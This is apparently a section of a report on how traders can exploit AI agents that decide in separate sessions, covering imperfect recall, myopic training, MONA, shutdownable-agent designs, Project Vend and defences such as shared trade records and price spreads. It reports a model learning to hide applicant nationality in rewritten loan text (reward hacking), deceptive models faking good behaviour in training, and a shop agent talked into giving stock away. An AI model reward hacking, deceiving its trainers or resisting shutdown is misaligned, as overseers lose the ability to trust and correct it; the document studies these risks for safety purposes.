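Neither causal nor evidential equilibria have the same protection. Suppose a trader asks two sessions, with different prompts, to each sign one part of a service agreement. The firm pays 1 dollar if both sign, 3 dollars if only one does, and nothing if neither does. If each session expects the other to sign, it signs too, because refusing would cost the firm 2 dollars more. Both signing is therefore a causal and an evidential equilibrium, and the firm loses a dollar for certain, although both sessions could have refused.

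The proof relies only on the best policy being worth at least zero, so any other policy whose value, calculated in the same way, is at least zero also protects the firm from sure loss. The firm needs to find the best policy only to make as much money as it can.

### How hard the best policy is to find

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so experts don't expect any method to be fast in every case.

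One of their proofs turns a logic puzzle into a game for forgetful sessions. The puzzle is a list of statements such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The game picks one statement at random and sends each of its three variables to a separate session. Each session sees only the name of its variable and answers "true" or "false". The firm earns 1 dollar if the answers satisfy the chosen statement. A session that sees "x" can't tell which statement it came from, so a fixed policy has to give the same answer about x every time. The firm can be certain of its dollar only if some assignment satisfies the whole list, and finding such an assignment is a standard example of a hard problem.

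The equilibria are easier to find. The table combines results from the 2023 and 2024 papers for a single agent.

| Standard | Very precise answer | Rough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante best policy (can it reach a given value?) | NP-complete | Still NP-hard |
| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

The entries for evidential equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that a computer can solve by making repeated small improvements, though it may need an enormous number of them. These results are for finding any equilibrium at all. Finding one that reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

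The problem changes if the trader is a player who responds to the agent's policy. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that several kinds of equilibrium based on session-by-session reasoning exist in every finite game. But a game may have no pair of policies in which each player does the best it can against the other. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a forgetful penalty taker who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, and can score only if the two choices match. If she always goes left, the goalkeeper will too. If both randomise, her two choices often differ, so she would do better to choose the same side both times. Deciding whether a game has such a pair is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems.

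These results describe worst cases, and a firm that faces three or four offers can find its best policy by hand. For larger problems, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several algorithms on 61 examples. In some, an agent can't tell a safety test from real use. In others, an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but for privacy reasons must forget everyone who is unsuitable. The remaining examples are random.

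Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy and proves it is the best, finished on only 28% of the examples. It failed on most problems with more than about 20,000 decision points and outcomes, or 100,000 for the safety tests. The other algorithms looked only for causal equilibria, and some handled problems with millions of decision points and outcomes. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, usually beat ordinary gradient descent. In about 70% of the examples, one version of it matched the highest value any algorithm found, compared with 44% for gradient descent.

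In the smaller examples for which the paper reports a finished Gurobi run, the faster algorithms also found the best policy, but they didn't always do so elsewhere. In one random problem, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.72 when its time ran out, while the faster algorithms found equilibria worth between 0.66 and 0.68. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. A firm that uses these algorithms should therefore calculate the value of the resulting policy, which is quick even for large problems, and refuse every offer if that value is below zero.

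## Whether myopic and episodic designs are safe from exploitation

The best policy for a long series of sessions can be hard to find, so a firm might prefer an agent that cares only about its current session. AI safety researchers have proposed agents like this for other reasons, and call them myopic. Some myopic agents are easier for a trader to exploit than a far-sighted agent, and when a myopic agent is safe, something other than its myopia protects it.

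### Three meanings of "myopic"

An agent can be myopic in any one of three ways without being myopic in the others:

- It may fail to foresee later offers. This is what Gustafsson calls myopic choice. The agent may care a great deal about the future and simply know nothing about it.
- It may give no weight to later results. Such an agent can know exactly what the broker will offer tomorrow and still ignore it. From here on, "myopic agent" means an agent of this kind.
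- Its developers may have trained it on reward that they count separately for each session, or even for each action. This is a fact about the training, and leaves open what the agent learned to care about.

Carlsmith argues, in a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, that training in short episodes can produce long-range goals even if it never rewards later results. This could happen if developers use the episodes to teach long-term planning. For example, they might score a model, within one session, on how good a ten-year business plan it writes. A model that wants the business to do well in ten years may write better plans, and the training would then reinforce that goal.

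### Why researchers wanted myopic agents

Evan Hubinger and other safety researchers worry about deceptive models, which behave well in training only because good behaviour will get them deployed, after which they can pursue other goals. Such a model gives up something now for a gain later. A myopic agent, which puts no weight on the future, would have no reason to do this. For the same reason, a myopic agent whose goal is to imitate a person would never imitate them badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier.

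Researchers illustrate myopia with a button that gains the agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. They want the agent to press it, because an agent that gives up a point for the sake of the next episode might also deceive. This is a reason to think myopia helps prevent deception, not that it makes agents hard to exploit. If the points were dollars, a firm using the agent would lose a net 9 dollars on every press.

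An agent that cares only about the present episode also won't necessarily press. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what the same agent did last time. If it presses, the earlier agent probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. It can expect 0 points if it refrains, so it does. Uncertainty about which episode it is in can also give an agent reason to refrain. Suppose that pressing loses the agent 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, including the present one if it is that late. An agent that thinks the chance of being in a late episode is above 10% then has a selfish reason not to press.

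### The hosting broker again

As we saw, the standard pump is easier to run when the firm's agent has cyclic preferences and lacks foresight. Indifference to later results is worse, because foresight then no longer helps. An agent that knew the broker's schedule and cared about the outcome could stop at contract C. A myopic agent can read the schedule in its instructions, but it doesn't care where the firm ends up. It prefers C to A now, so it swaps, and the agents in later sessions do the same.

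Suppose every session can see everything the firm holds and ranks total holdings in the same fixed order. The rule of strict improvement then blocks every pump. A far-sighted agent that followed this rule would be just as safe, so the protection comes from the ranking, not from myopia. The ranking must also reflect future payoffs, since it has to place a bond that matures tomorrow above one that has expired, even though neither pays anything today.

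Many deployments give each session a fresh budget and judge it by what it does with that budget. Suppose each session starts with 100 dollars and is scored on its closing balance. A supplier offers the agent 5 dollars in cash to sign a contract for a worthless service, and the 20-dollar bill arrives after the session ends. The agent signs and closes the session with 105 dollars. The firm using the agent pays the bill from its general account, and the next session starts with 100 dollars, so the agent signs again. Each session records a gain of 5 dollars, while the firm loses 15.

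To see where the money goes, let aₖ be the firm's total money when session k starts and bₖ its total when that session ends. Over n sessions, the firm's money changes by

bₙ − a₁ = Σ (bₖ − aₖ) + Σ (aₖ₊₁ − bₖ).

The first sum covers what happens during sessions, and the second covers what happens between them. Myopic sessions try to increase only the first sum. A trader can therefore exploit the firm even if every session makes a gain, as long as the firm loses more between sessions.

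### A pump at the session boundary

The firm can lose even when nothing happens in the gaps between sessions. In this constructed example, it runs one session a day and owns an asset that will pay 1 dollar tomorrow. Today's session counts only today's money, so it values the asset at 0 and sells it to a trader for 0.01 dollars. The asset will pay 1 dollar before tomorrow's session ends, so that session buys it back for 0.99 dollars.

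| | Today's session | Tomorrow's session | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset sold for 0.01 | +0.01 | | +0.01 |
| Asset bought back for 0.99 | | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Asset pays 1 dollar | | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Each session gains one cent by its own accounting, but the firm ends with $0.02 instead of the $1 it would have had by keeping the asset, a loss of $0.98. If the asset pays $1 every day, the trader can buy it each evening and sell it back each morning, taking $0.98 a day for as long as the payments continue.

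In this version, the firm closes each day with slightly more cash than it had the day before, so someone who checks only the closing balances could easily miss the pump. In a version with debt, the closing balance falls. The trader pays today's session 0.01 dollars to sign a promise that the firm will pay 1 dollar tomorrow. Tomorrow the trader offers to cancel the promise for 0.99 dollars, and the new session agrees because it would otherwise owe the full dollar. Each session does a cent better than if it had refused, but the firm ends up 0.98 dollars poorer. This works even if the firm owns nothing at the start.

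Better memory or foresight wouldn't help here. Today's session would still gain a cent by selling the asset if it knew tomorrow's price, and tomorrow's session would still gain a cent by buying it back if it could read the asset's whole history. The problem is that the sessions' objectives differ from the firm's, even though neither session has cyclic preferences or incoherent credences, or is mistaken about its own objective. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's figures has a similar incentive to offer a ruinous discount to customers who order early.

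Let c be the lowest price at which a session will sell the asset at the end of the day, and let o be the highest price the next session will pay in the morning. The trader can make almost o − c per round. In the example, c is 0 and o is 1.

One remedy is to credit each session with the assets it leaves behind, valued at the price the next session would pay. The trader could still gain up to 0.10 per round if the closing value were 0.90, but nothing if it were 1. Trading firms value their positions at the end of each day for similar reasons. But this remedy makes the agent act as if it cared about later sessions, and the firm's safety depends on whoever sets the closing values.

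Extending the agent's horizon doesn't remove the boundary. A session that counts both today and tomorrow will keep an asset that pays tomorrow but give away one that pays the day after. The next session will buy that asset back, because the payment is now within its horizon. Gradual discounting works much better than a sharp cut-off. If a session values a dollar one day away at 0.99, the trader can make at most a cent per day, which may be no more than a fair charge for paying the firm a day early.

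The firm could also forbid trades that involve payments outside the session. This stops both versions of the pump but rules out ordinary saving, credit and insurance.

### Incentives that leak between episodes

The boundary pump works only if sessions ignore the future, and developers can't be sure of achieving this by setting the weight on future reward to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a learner can pick up long-range behaviour anyway. Their motivating example was a system that recommends news articles, which can improve its score by predicting its readers better or by changing them until they are easier to predict. They wanted the learner to ignore the benefits of changing its readers, and devised simple tests of whether it does.

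In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.50 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.50 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that ignores future reward should therefore defect, and this counts as passing. An agent that mostly cooperates fails.

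Ordinary learners that put no weight on future reward almost always passed the test, but learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The method compares learners after their own earlier actions have affected their results, so cooperative learners can rank higher.

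Even a single learner sometimes failed. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, with the learner set to pick a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled into mostly cooperating. Whenever defecting began to look better, the learner defected several times in a row, received −0.50 for most of those rounds, and went back to cooperating. These failures required a particular starting point, including one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always came to defect.

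As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This mostly solved the problem in the simple tests, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting. In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also made its readers' interests drift faster, and moving the learners had no clear effect on the drift.

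A trader could exploit the learners that passed this test, so a firm worried about traders should prefer the ones that failed. An agent that always defects averages −0.50 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. If the rewards are dollars, defecting gains the agent 50 cents now and loses it a dollar next time, which is the same kind of deal as the promise in the boundary pump. The learners that failed the test would have refused that deal.

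Leaked incentives are still a poor defence. The same Q-learning procedure produced cooperators in some runs and defectors in others, so a firm couldn't have known from a description of the training which it had. Krueger and colleagues also used tiny learners, most of which had a single number as their policy in this test, so there is little reason to expect the same failure rates from a language model. A firm can test its trained model by offering it a small gain now for a larger loss next session, but a trader can run the same test.

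### Approval from an overseer

If myopic agents need some account of the future, a person could supply it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes the method as optimising each action against a human's sense of whether such actions are generally good.

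Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. With MONA, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent receives no credit for what later happens. It therefore has no incentive to set up a later success by a route the overseer doesn't understand, though it still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for the present action by misleading them.

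Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve them. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it might describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this.

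A good overseer would also stop the boundary pump. Selling the asset earns an immediate reward of 0.01, but an overseer who knows that the asset will pay 1 dollar tomorrow gives the sale an approval of −1. The total is −0.99, so the agent keeps the asset.

However, protection of this kind is only as good as the overseer's consistency. Let A(x→y) be the approval, in dollars, for swapping holding x for holding y instead of staying put. An agent trained on these approvals will pay any fee up to that amount. A trader who takes the firm from x to y to z and back to x can therefore collect up to

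A(x→y) + A(y→z) + A(z→x).

If the overseer values every holding by a single function V, then A(x→y) = V(y) − V(x), and the terms cancel over any round trip, so the trader can't make money on one. But suppose the overseer compares hosting contracts by the two-out-of-three rule and thinks each swap is worth a dollar. The sum over the cycle is then 3 dollars, and the firm loses what it lost to the original broker. MONA would still be working as designed, since the agent does exactly what the overseer approves of.

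Dividing the overseer's work could introduce the same fault. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't judge an action alone might commission a research team or open a prediction market. A team that decides approvals by majority vote could approve a cycle of swaps. Farquhar and colleagues also found that agents in a small grid world could perform well even when the overseer's estimates contained a lot of random error. Resisting a trader is harder than coping with random error, because the trader will look for the comparisons on which the errors add up.

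The obvious fix, withdrawing approval from the swaps because the firm has lost 3 dollars, would make approval depend on outcomes, which MONA is meant to avoid. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The hidden nationality reappeared because the model being trained learned to write summaries that steered the fixed copy. So a myopic agent can learn a two-step trick if its approval contains information about the second step.

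The firm can check an overseer's approvals for cycles without looking at outcomes. It only has to collect the approvals for a set of possible swaps and add them up around each round trip. If any sum is above zero, a trader could exploit an agent trained on those approvals, and the overseer can revise them before training starts.

This check covers only what the training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for reward hacking but can't guarantee that the resulting agent never does it. A language model's earlier training could also leave it with habits that the overseer never approved, such as favouring the first option in a list. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect better monitoring to be enough.

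### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes learning much harder and brings no clear gain in safety. In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which of its actions led there. To train a myopic agent, the supervisor has to judge each action in advance. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, learned from wins and losses. Ngo thinks its developers would have taken years longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

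Ngo also showed that every scheme of myopic approval is equivalent to some scheme of ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s, let s′ be the situation that follows, and let γ be the weight on the next step. A far-sighted agent will behave in the same way as the myopic one if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′).

If approval reflects long-run consequences, both agents have reason to think about those consequences. Myopic training then gives no assurance of a myopic agent.

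This result shows that a consistent agent can still be exploited. Suppose the overseer approves every hosting swap at 1 dollar and staying put at 0, and let γ be 0.9. The equivalent far-sighted agent receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 for each swap and 0 − 0.9 = −0.90 each time it stays put. Swapping forever maximises its long-run reward, so it is consistent, but the broker collects a fee on every swap. The agent is rewarded for swapping itself, which is worth nothing to the firm. If the reward depended only on what the firm holds, and a swap changed only the holding, the approvals would cancel around every cycle.

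Ngo's other main argument is about manipulation. Suppose a myopic agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished novel would contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to show whether the book will sell, it may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to influence the supervisor. Ngo concludes that supervision good enough to train a capable agent will bring back the dangers that myopia was supposed to remove.

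Rohin Shah, later one of MONA's developers, agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but still defended the training. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous action optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to, because the supervisor would have to approve of the disastrous action itself. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by going in circles. A person asked to approve each move would have stopped approving once the boat began to circle. Shah also expected supervisors, with help from other AI systems, to understand more than the agent they were training.

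They disagree partly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Money pumps are a difficult case for Shah's side because every swap in the hosting cycle looks sensible, and a supervisor who sees one swap per session sees nothing as clearly wrong as a boat going in circles. Ngo considered letting the supervisor watch a series of actions before approving any of them. This would expose the cycle, but he recognised that it also gives the agent more chance to manipulate the supervisor. The version of MONA's loan experiment that used outcome-based approval supports that concern.

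Hubinger replied that the manipulation argument does not apply to imitation, because training measures only how closely the agent's answer matches what the overseer would have done, not the consequences of the agent's actions. That may be right about manipulation, but an agent that imitates an overseer with cyclic preferences will also imitate the overseer's trades.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

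*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley, whose rule for incomplete preferences appeared earlier, calls each possible life of an agent a trajectory and measures its length by when shutdown comes. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, it prefers earning the user 20 dollars in two days to earning 10 dollars in two days, but has no preference between either of these and earning 5 dollars in one day.

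Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that produces these random choices. The agent goes through many episodes and earns less reward if it keeps choosing the same episode length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to randomise, like the absent-minded driver. The reward deliberately depends on other episodes, even though the agent's memory ends with each one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that agents Cullen and colleagues trained this way came close to the ideal in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer.

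These preferences are incomplete, so an agent that decides in separate sessions may be vulnerable to the pump described earlier. Suppose the firm has a two-day service. A trader offers to swap it for a one-day service, then offers the two-day service back for 100 dollars. The agent has no preference in either case, so it accepts each offer with some probability. If that probability is one half and the trader repeats refused offers to fresh sessions, the round trip takes four offers on average. The fee can be any size, because Thornley intends the agent to lack a preference between the two services however much either is improved or worsened. Keeping the present holding whenever there is no preference would block the pump, but it would also replace the random choices that define this design. Thornley adds that some choices have no obvious present holding to keep.

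Thornley's main answer is resolute choice. He accepts that some philosophers consider it irrational, but thinks a designer only needs it to be possible. Across separate sessions, resolute choice again requires a plan in the standing instructions or a record of what the firm gave up.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a choice rule that provably makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to every "forcing" money pump, meaning one in which the agent's preferences require it to take each step. The two-day service is at risk from a different kind of pump, in which no session is required to accept the trader's offer but the trader waits until one does.

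Another part of Thornley's theory offers a better defence. He argues that a competent agent will never be certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options will leave some chance of every possible run length. The agent then compares two options separately at each length, ignoring how likely each option makes that length. He calls this property Neutrality. Suppose that accepting the trader's first offer raised the chance of a one-day run from 10% to 90%, and that paying 100 dollars would restore the original chances. Whether the run lasts one day or two, paying leaves the firm 100 dollars worse off, so the agent is certain to refuse and the pump fails. An agent that takes the stated dates as certain during a session wouldn't get this protection.

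Neutrality can cost the firm money, as another constructed example shows. An agent earns 10 dollars a day and will run for one or two days. It has a 90% chance of running for two, so its expected earnings are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 dollars. A rival firm offers the agent a cent to accept a change that cuts this chance to 10%. The agent accepts because it will have earned a cent more whichever day it is shut down. Its expected earnings fall to 0.9 × 10.01 + 0.1 × 20.01 = 11.01 dollars.

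Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for 10 dollars to protect your car. You would rather not have paid whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but refusing is a mistake because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that his agent isn't making this mistake, because it has no preference between a short run and a long one. However, the firm that owns the agent does have such a preference, and it has given up 8 dollars of expected earnings in exchange for a cent.

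## Ways to remove the vulnerability, and whether to

A firm can avoid being exploited without a perfectly consistent model by changing what information each session gets, what it may trade and at what prices. Some of these changes cost very little, but many of commercial agents' losses so far came from persuasion, which calls for different remedies.

### How commercial agents have lost money

The fullest record comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, through a chat app. It lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it then let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It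 also gave some items away.

Most of this was persuasion. When a customer pleads for a discount and gets one, the agent has made a single trade on terms it should have refused.

The shop's worst loss was closer to a money pump. Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without research. The purchase and the sales each seemed acceptable to Claudius at the time, but together they were certain to lose money. No customer had to plan this or remember anything. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius had to rely on notes. For the second phase, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item.

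Claudius was also inconsistent over time. It announced a plan to drop discount codes and was offering them again within days, so a customer could get a discount by waiting. But Anthropic doesn't report anyone trading with the shop in a circle. The nearest attempt came in the second phase, when employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which takes only one bad price rather than a series of trades.

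The *Wall Street Journal* later tested the shop in its newsroom. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a journalist who made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. To Vima, which republished the story, adds that Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying. A fresh session shown only the terms, a free PlayStation, would probably have refused. By the test suggested earlier, this was manipulation, and coherent credences wouldn't have prevented it.

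Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, studied persuasion more systematically, using 100 scripts in which customers of airlines, hotels and other businesses try to get benefits they aren't entitled to. The five models tested gave in to a minority of the attempts overall, but to more than half in airline support. The most effective technique split an improper request into harmless-looking parts and had the agent combine them. A money pump also combines steps that look harmless separately, but here all the parts arrived in one message, so better memory wouldn't have helped. The models had no tools and controlled no money, and Zhang scored only their first replies, so the study measured what they would agree to without measuring their losses.

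Anthropic found that procedures helped. In the second phase, it required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and weeks with a loss became rare. Adding a second agent as a manager worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

### A shared record of trades

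The most direct remedy for forgetting is a record that every session reads before it trades. This record can be much shorter than a full history.

The firm can avoid a sure loss from bets by tracking one number per outcome. Let vⱼ be the firm's total gain in outcome j from the bets it has accepted so far, and suppose that sessions refuse any bet that would make every vⱼ negative. The totals start at zero, and each accepted bet leaves at least one of them at zero or above, so the firm can never reach a sure loss. In the weather example, the first purchase leaves the firm with +0.40 if it rains and −0.60 if it doesn't. The second purchase would make both totals −0.20, so the session refuses it. This works even if the sessions' credences are incoherent.

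Swaps need a different record, depending on how the sessions rank the contracts.

| What the sessions trade | Least the record must hold | What a session refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, ranked without cycles | The present holding, including cash | Any swap that isn't a strict improvement |
| Contracts, ranked in a cycle | For each contract held so far, the most cash the firm has had with it | Any return to a contract with less cash than that |
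| Bets | The total gain or loss in each outcome | Any bet that would make every total negative |

In the hosting example, the third session would see that the firm once held contract A with 3 dollars more, and would refuse to go back to it. The firm would still have paid 2 dollars and be left with contract B, which its policy ranks below A, but the broker couldn't collect any more by repeating the cycle. (The cash figure should count only money from swaps, or an electricity bill could block a good trade.)

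The rule for bets prevents only sure losses. A trader could still leave the firm with a one-cent gain in some far-fetched outcome and a large loss in all the others. The list of outcomes can also be very long. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events, for example, have more than a million possible combinations. In that case, it is easier to store the open bets and have a program check each new offer against them.

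Parallel sessions cause another problem, because sessions that read the record at the same moment can't see what the others are about to accept. The firm can make them take turns, which is slow, or have a single program approve every trade. A program is also more reliable than a note in the context, because a session may ignore the note. Claudius had a tool for keeping notes and still brought back the discounts it had decided to drop. An attacker can also tamper with stored memory. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes experiments in which false instructions planted in an agent's memory carried over into new sessions.

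### One price list for every session

The firm could instead stop letting sessions set prices. It would publish one list of prices, or one function that gives the dollar value of every possible holding, and the sessions would look prices up. If the values come from one function, the gains and losses around any round trip cancel, as they did for the overseer's approvals. If the list contains probabilities, the firm can check them for Dutch books before publishing it. Sessions need no memory of each other, because they all use the same prices.

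The list has to cover everything a customer can ask for. A shop with fixed prices and negotiable discount codes doesn't have fixed prices.

The main disadvantage is that lists go out of date. If the list prices a bet on rain at 0.60 and the weather service then issues a storm warning, the first trader to hear about it can buy at the old price. Updating the list can also let a trader profit, as in the earlier storm-warning example, where the evening price of rain didn't match the morning price of a bet conditional on the warning. To prevent this, the morning list should include the price that rain will have if there is a warning, and the evening list should use that price unless something else has happened.

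A single list also leaves out information that is available in only one session. The agent may have read a document in that session suggesting that the listed price is badly wrong, but it must still trade at that price or decline. A consistent list can still be wrong. If the firm lists metal cubes below cost, the agent will sell them below cost in every session.

### Deciding related offers together

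The firm could hold offers for a day, sort them by subject and give each group to one session. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in one query removed nearly all the arbitrage profit.

This also prevents missed gains, which the record's rule for bets does not. In the promotion described earlier, two sessions took cash instead of a pair of free bets that was worth more. Neither session lost anything, so the record would have given neither a reason to refuse the cash. A session that saw both offers could have added up the results and taken the bets.

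Holding offers takes time, and some will expire. The choice of which offers to group also matters, because GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when a query paired loosely related events. The greater weakness is that the trader chooses when to make each offer, and can usually get two bets into different groups by sending the bet on rain today and the bet on no rain tomorrow. Grouping therefore works best when the firm controls the timing, as when it invites bids for a contract by a deadline. Otherwise the firm needs a record as well.

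### Limits on trades

A limit on trading caps the total an agent can be exploited for, though it doesn't make the agent less exploitable per trade. If L is the arbitrage profit per dollar staked and the firm allows a total stake of T, a trader can guarantee at most L × T. With a limit of 10,000 dollars a day, that would be about 21 dollars a day at GPT-OSS-120B's average and about 1,990 dollars at Mistral Small 3.2's. For swaps, the cap is the number allowed times the largest fee a session will pay. If the firm may change its hosting contract only once a month, the broker can collect at most 12 dollars a year.

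The firm should also limit how often a trader can repeat an offer. When sessions answer at random, a trader can profit from unlikely answers by asking repeatedly. The firm can prevent this by storing the first answer to each offer and reusing it whenever a trader repeats the offer.

Limits block good trades along with bad ones, and a trader with several accounts can get around a per-customer limit. Limits also have to cover every way the agent can give away money. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius could spend up to 80 dollars on each purchase in the newsroom trial. That cap did not limit what it could give away.

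### Adding a spread to every price

Suppose an agent with a credence of p will pay at most p − s for a one-dollar bet and will sell one for no less than p + s. Dealers in financial markets protect themselves in a similar way, and call the gap between their buying and selling prices the spread. The amount of protection follows from the formula for arbitrage profit, but this is a constructed result that Andrews and Sarkar didn't test.

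Every unit the trader stakes now costs s more than before, whether the trader is buying or selling. If the trader stakes bᵢ on event i, the profit in outcome j is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) − s Σᵢ |bᵢ|.

With a total stake of 1, the second term equals s in every outcome. It lowers the trader's worst result by s for every set of bets, so the best set doesn't change and its guaranteed profit falls from L to L − s. Once s reaches L, the trader can't guarantee any profit.

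In the weather example, both credences were 0.60 and L was 0.10. With s at 0.04, each session pays 0.56. The firm pays 1.12 for bets that return 1.00, so it loses 0.12, or 0.06 per unit on a total stake of 2. With s at 0.10, each session pays 0.50 and the firm breaks even.

A spread equal to GPT-OSS-120B's average L, 0.0021, would be too small, because a trader can wait for the few stock-days when L is much higher. The table shows the effect of different values of s on the stock-day described earlier, when L was 0.0111. The cost estimates assume that the agent's credences are accurate and that honest customers offer it bets with expected gains spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents per one-dollar bet.

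| s | Trader's guaranteed profit per unit | Good bets refused | Expected gains forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0111 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0021 | 0.0090 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.0200 | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1994 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The bets the agent refuses are the least profitable ones, so it gives up a much smaller share of its gains than of its bets. A spread of two cents would therefore protect a firm using GPT-OSS-120B at little cost. The last row uses the average L for Mistral Small 3.2. A firm using that model would have to refuse every bet in this example, so it should find another model or another defence.

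A firm also can't measure L once and assume it will stay the same, because L varies with the events and the wording, and even a change of date can matter. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about one day's return two years ahead instead of the next day's, the average was 0.0080, nearly four times as high. The firm should measure L on the widest range of questions and wordings it expects to trade on, and set s above the highest value it finds.

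The same method works for swaps. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the most that sessions will pay for the three swaps in a cycle, the trader can collect up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃. If sessions must keep a margin of m on every swap, this maximum falls by 3m, so a margin equal to the average of w₁, w₂ and w₃ stops the pump.

A model's preference for one position in a list can itself provide this margin. Suppose sessions value the first option b dollars more than they otherwise would. The earlier pump worked because the broker always listed the swap first. If the firm's software rewrites every offer so that "stay with the present contract" comes first, the bias counts against every swap. A session that otherwise prefers A to B by d dollars will pay at most −b − d to move to B and d − b to move back. These add up to −2b, so the broker would lose at least 2b on each round trip. This works only if the bias always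 favours the same position, so the firm has to test whether it does.

### Training for coherence

All of these defences leave the model's own inconsistency in place. Andrews suggests training it out, using theorems under which behaviour satisfies certain rules if and only if some single objective explains it. For each theorem, he defines a penalty that is zero when such an objective exists and grows with how far the behaviour breaks the rules. A developer would generate artificial choices, record the model's answers and use the penalty in training, without needing to know the right answers.

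For stated probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit. For purchases, Andrews uses a theorem by Afriat to measure how far budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The third penalty, which relies on a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together, because a model might have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to use the probabilities when it chooses.

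A hypothetical example shows what the third penalty adds. An agent buys bets on tomorrow's weather twice, with the same forecast both times. Each bet pays 1 dollar if it wins.

| | Price of rain | Price of no rain | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 on rain, 3 on no rain |
| Large budget | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20 on rain, 30 on no rain |

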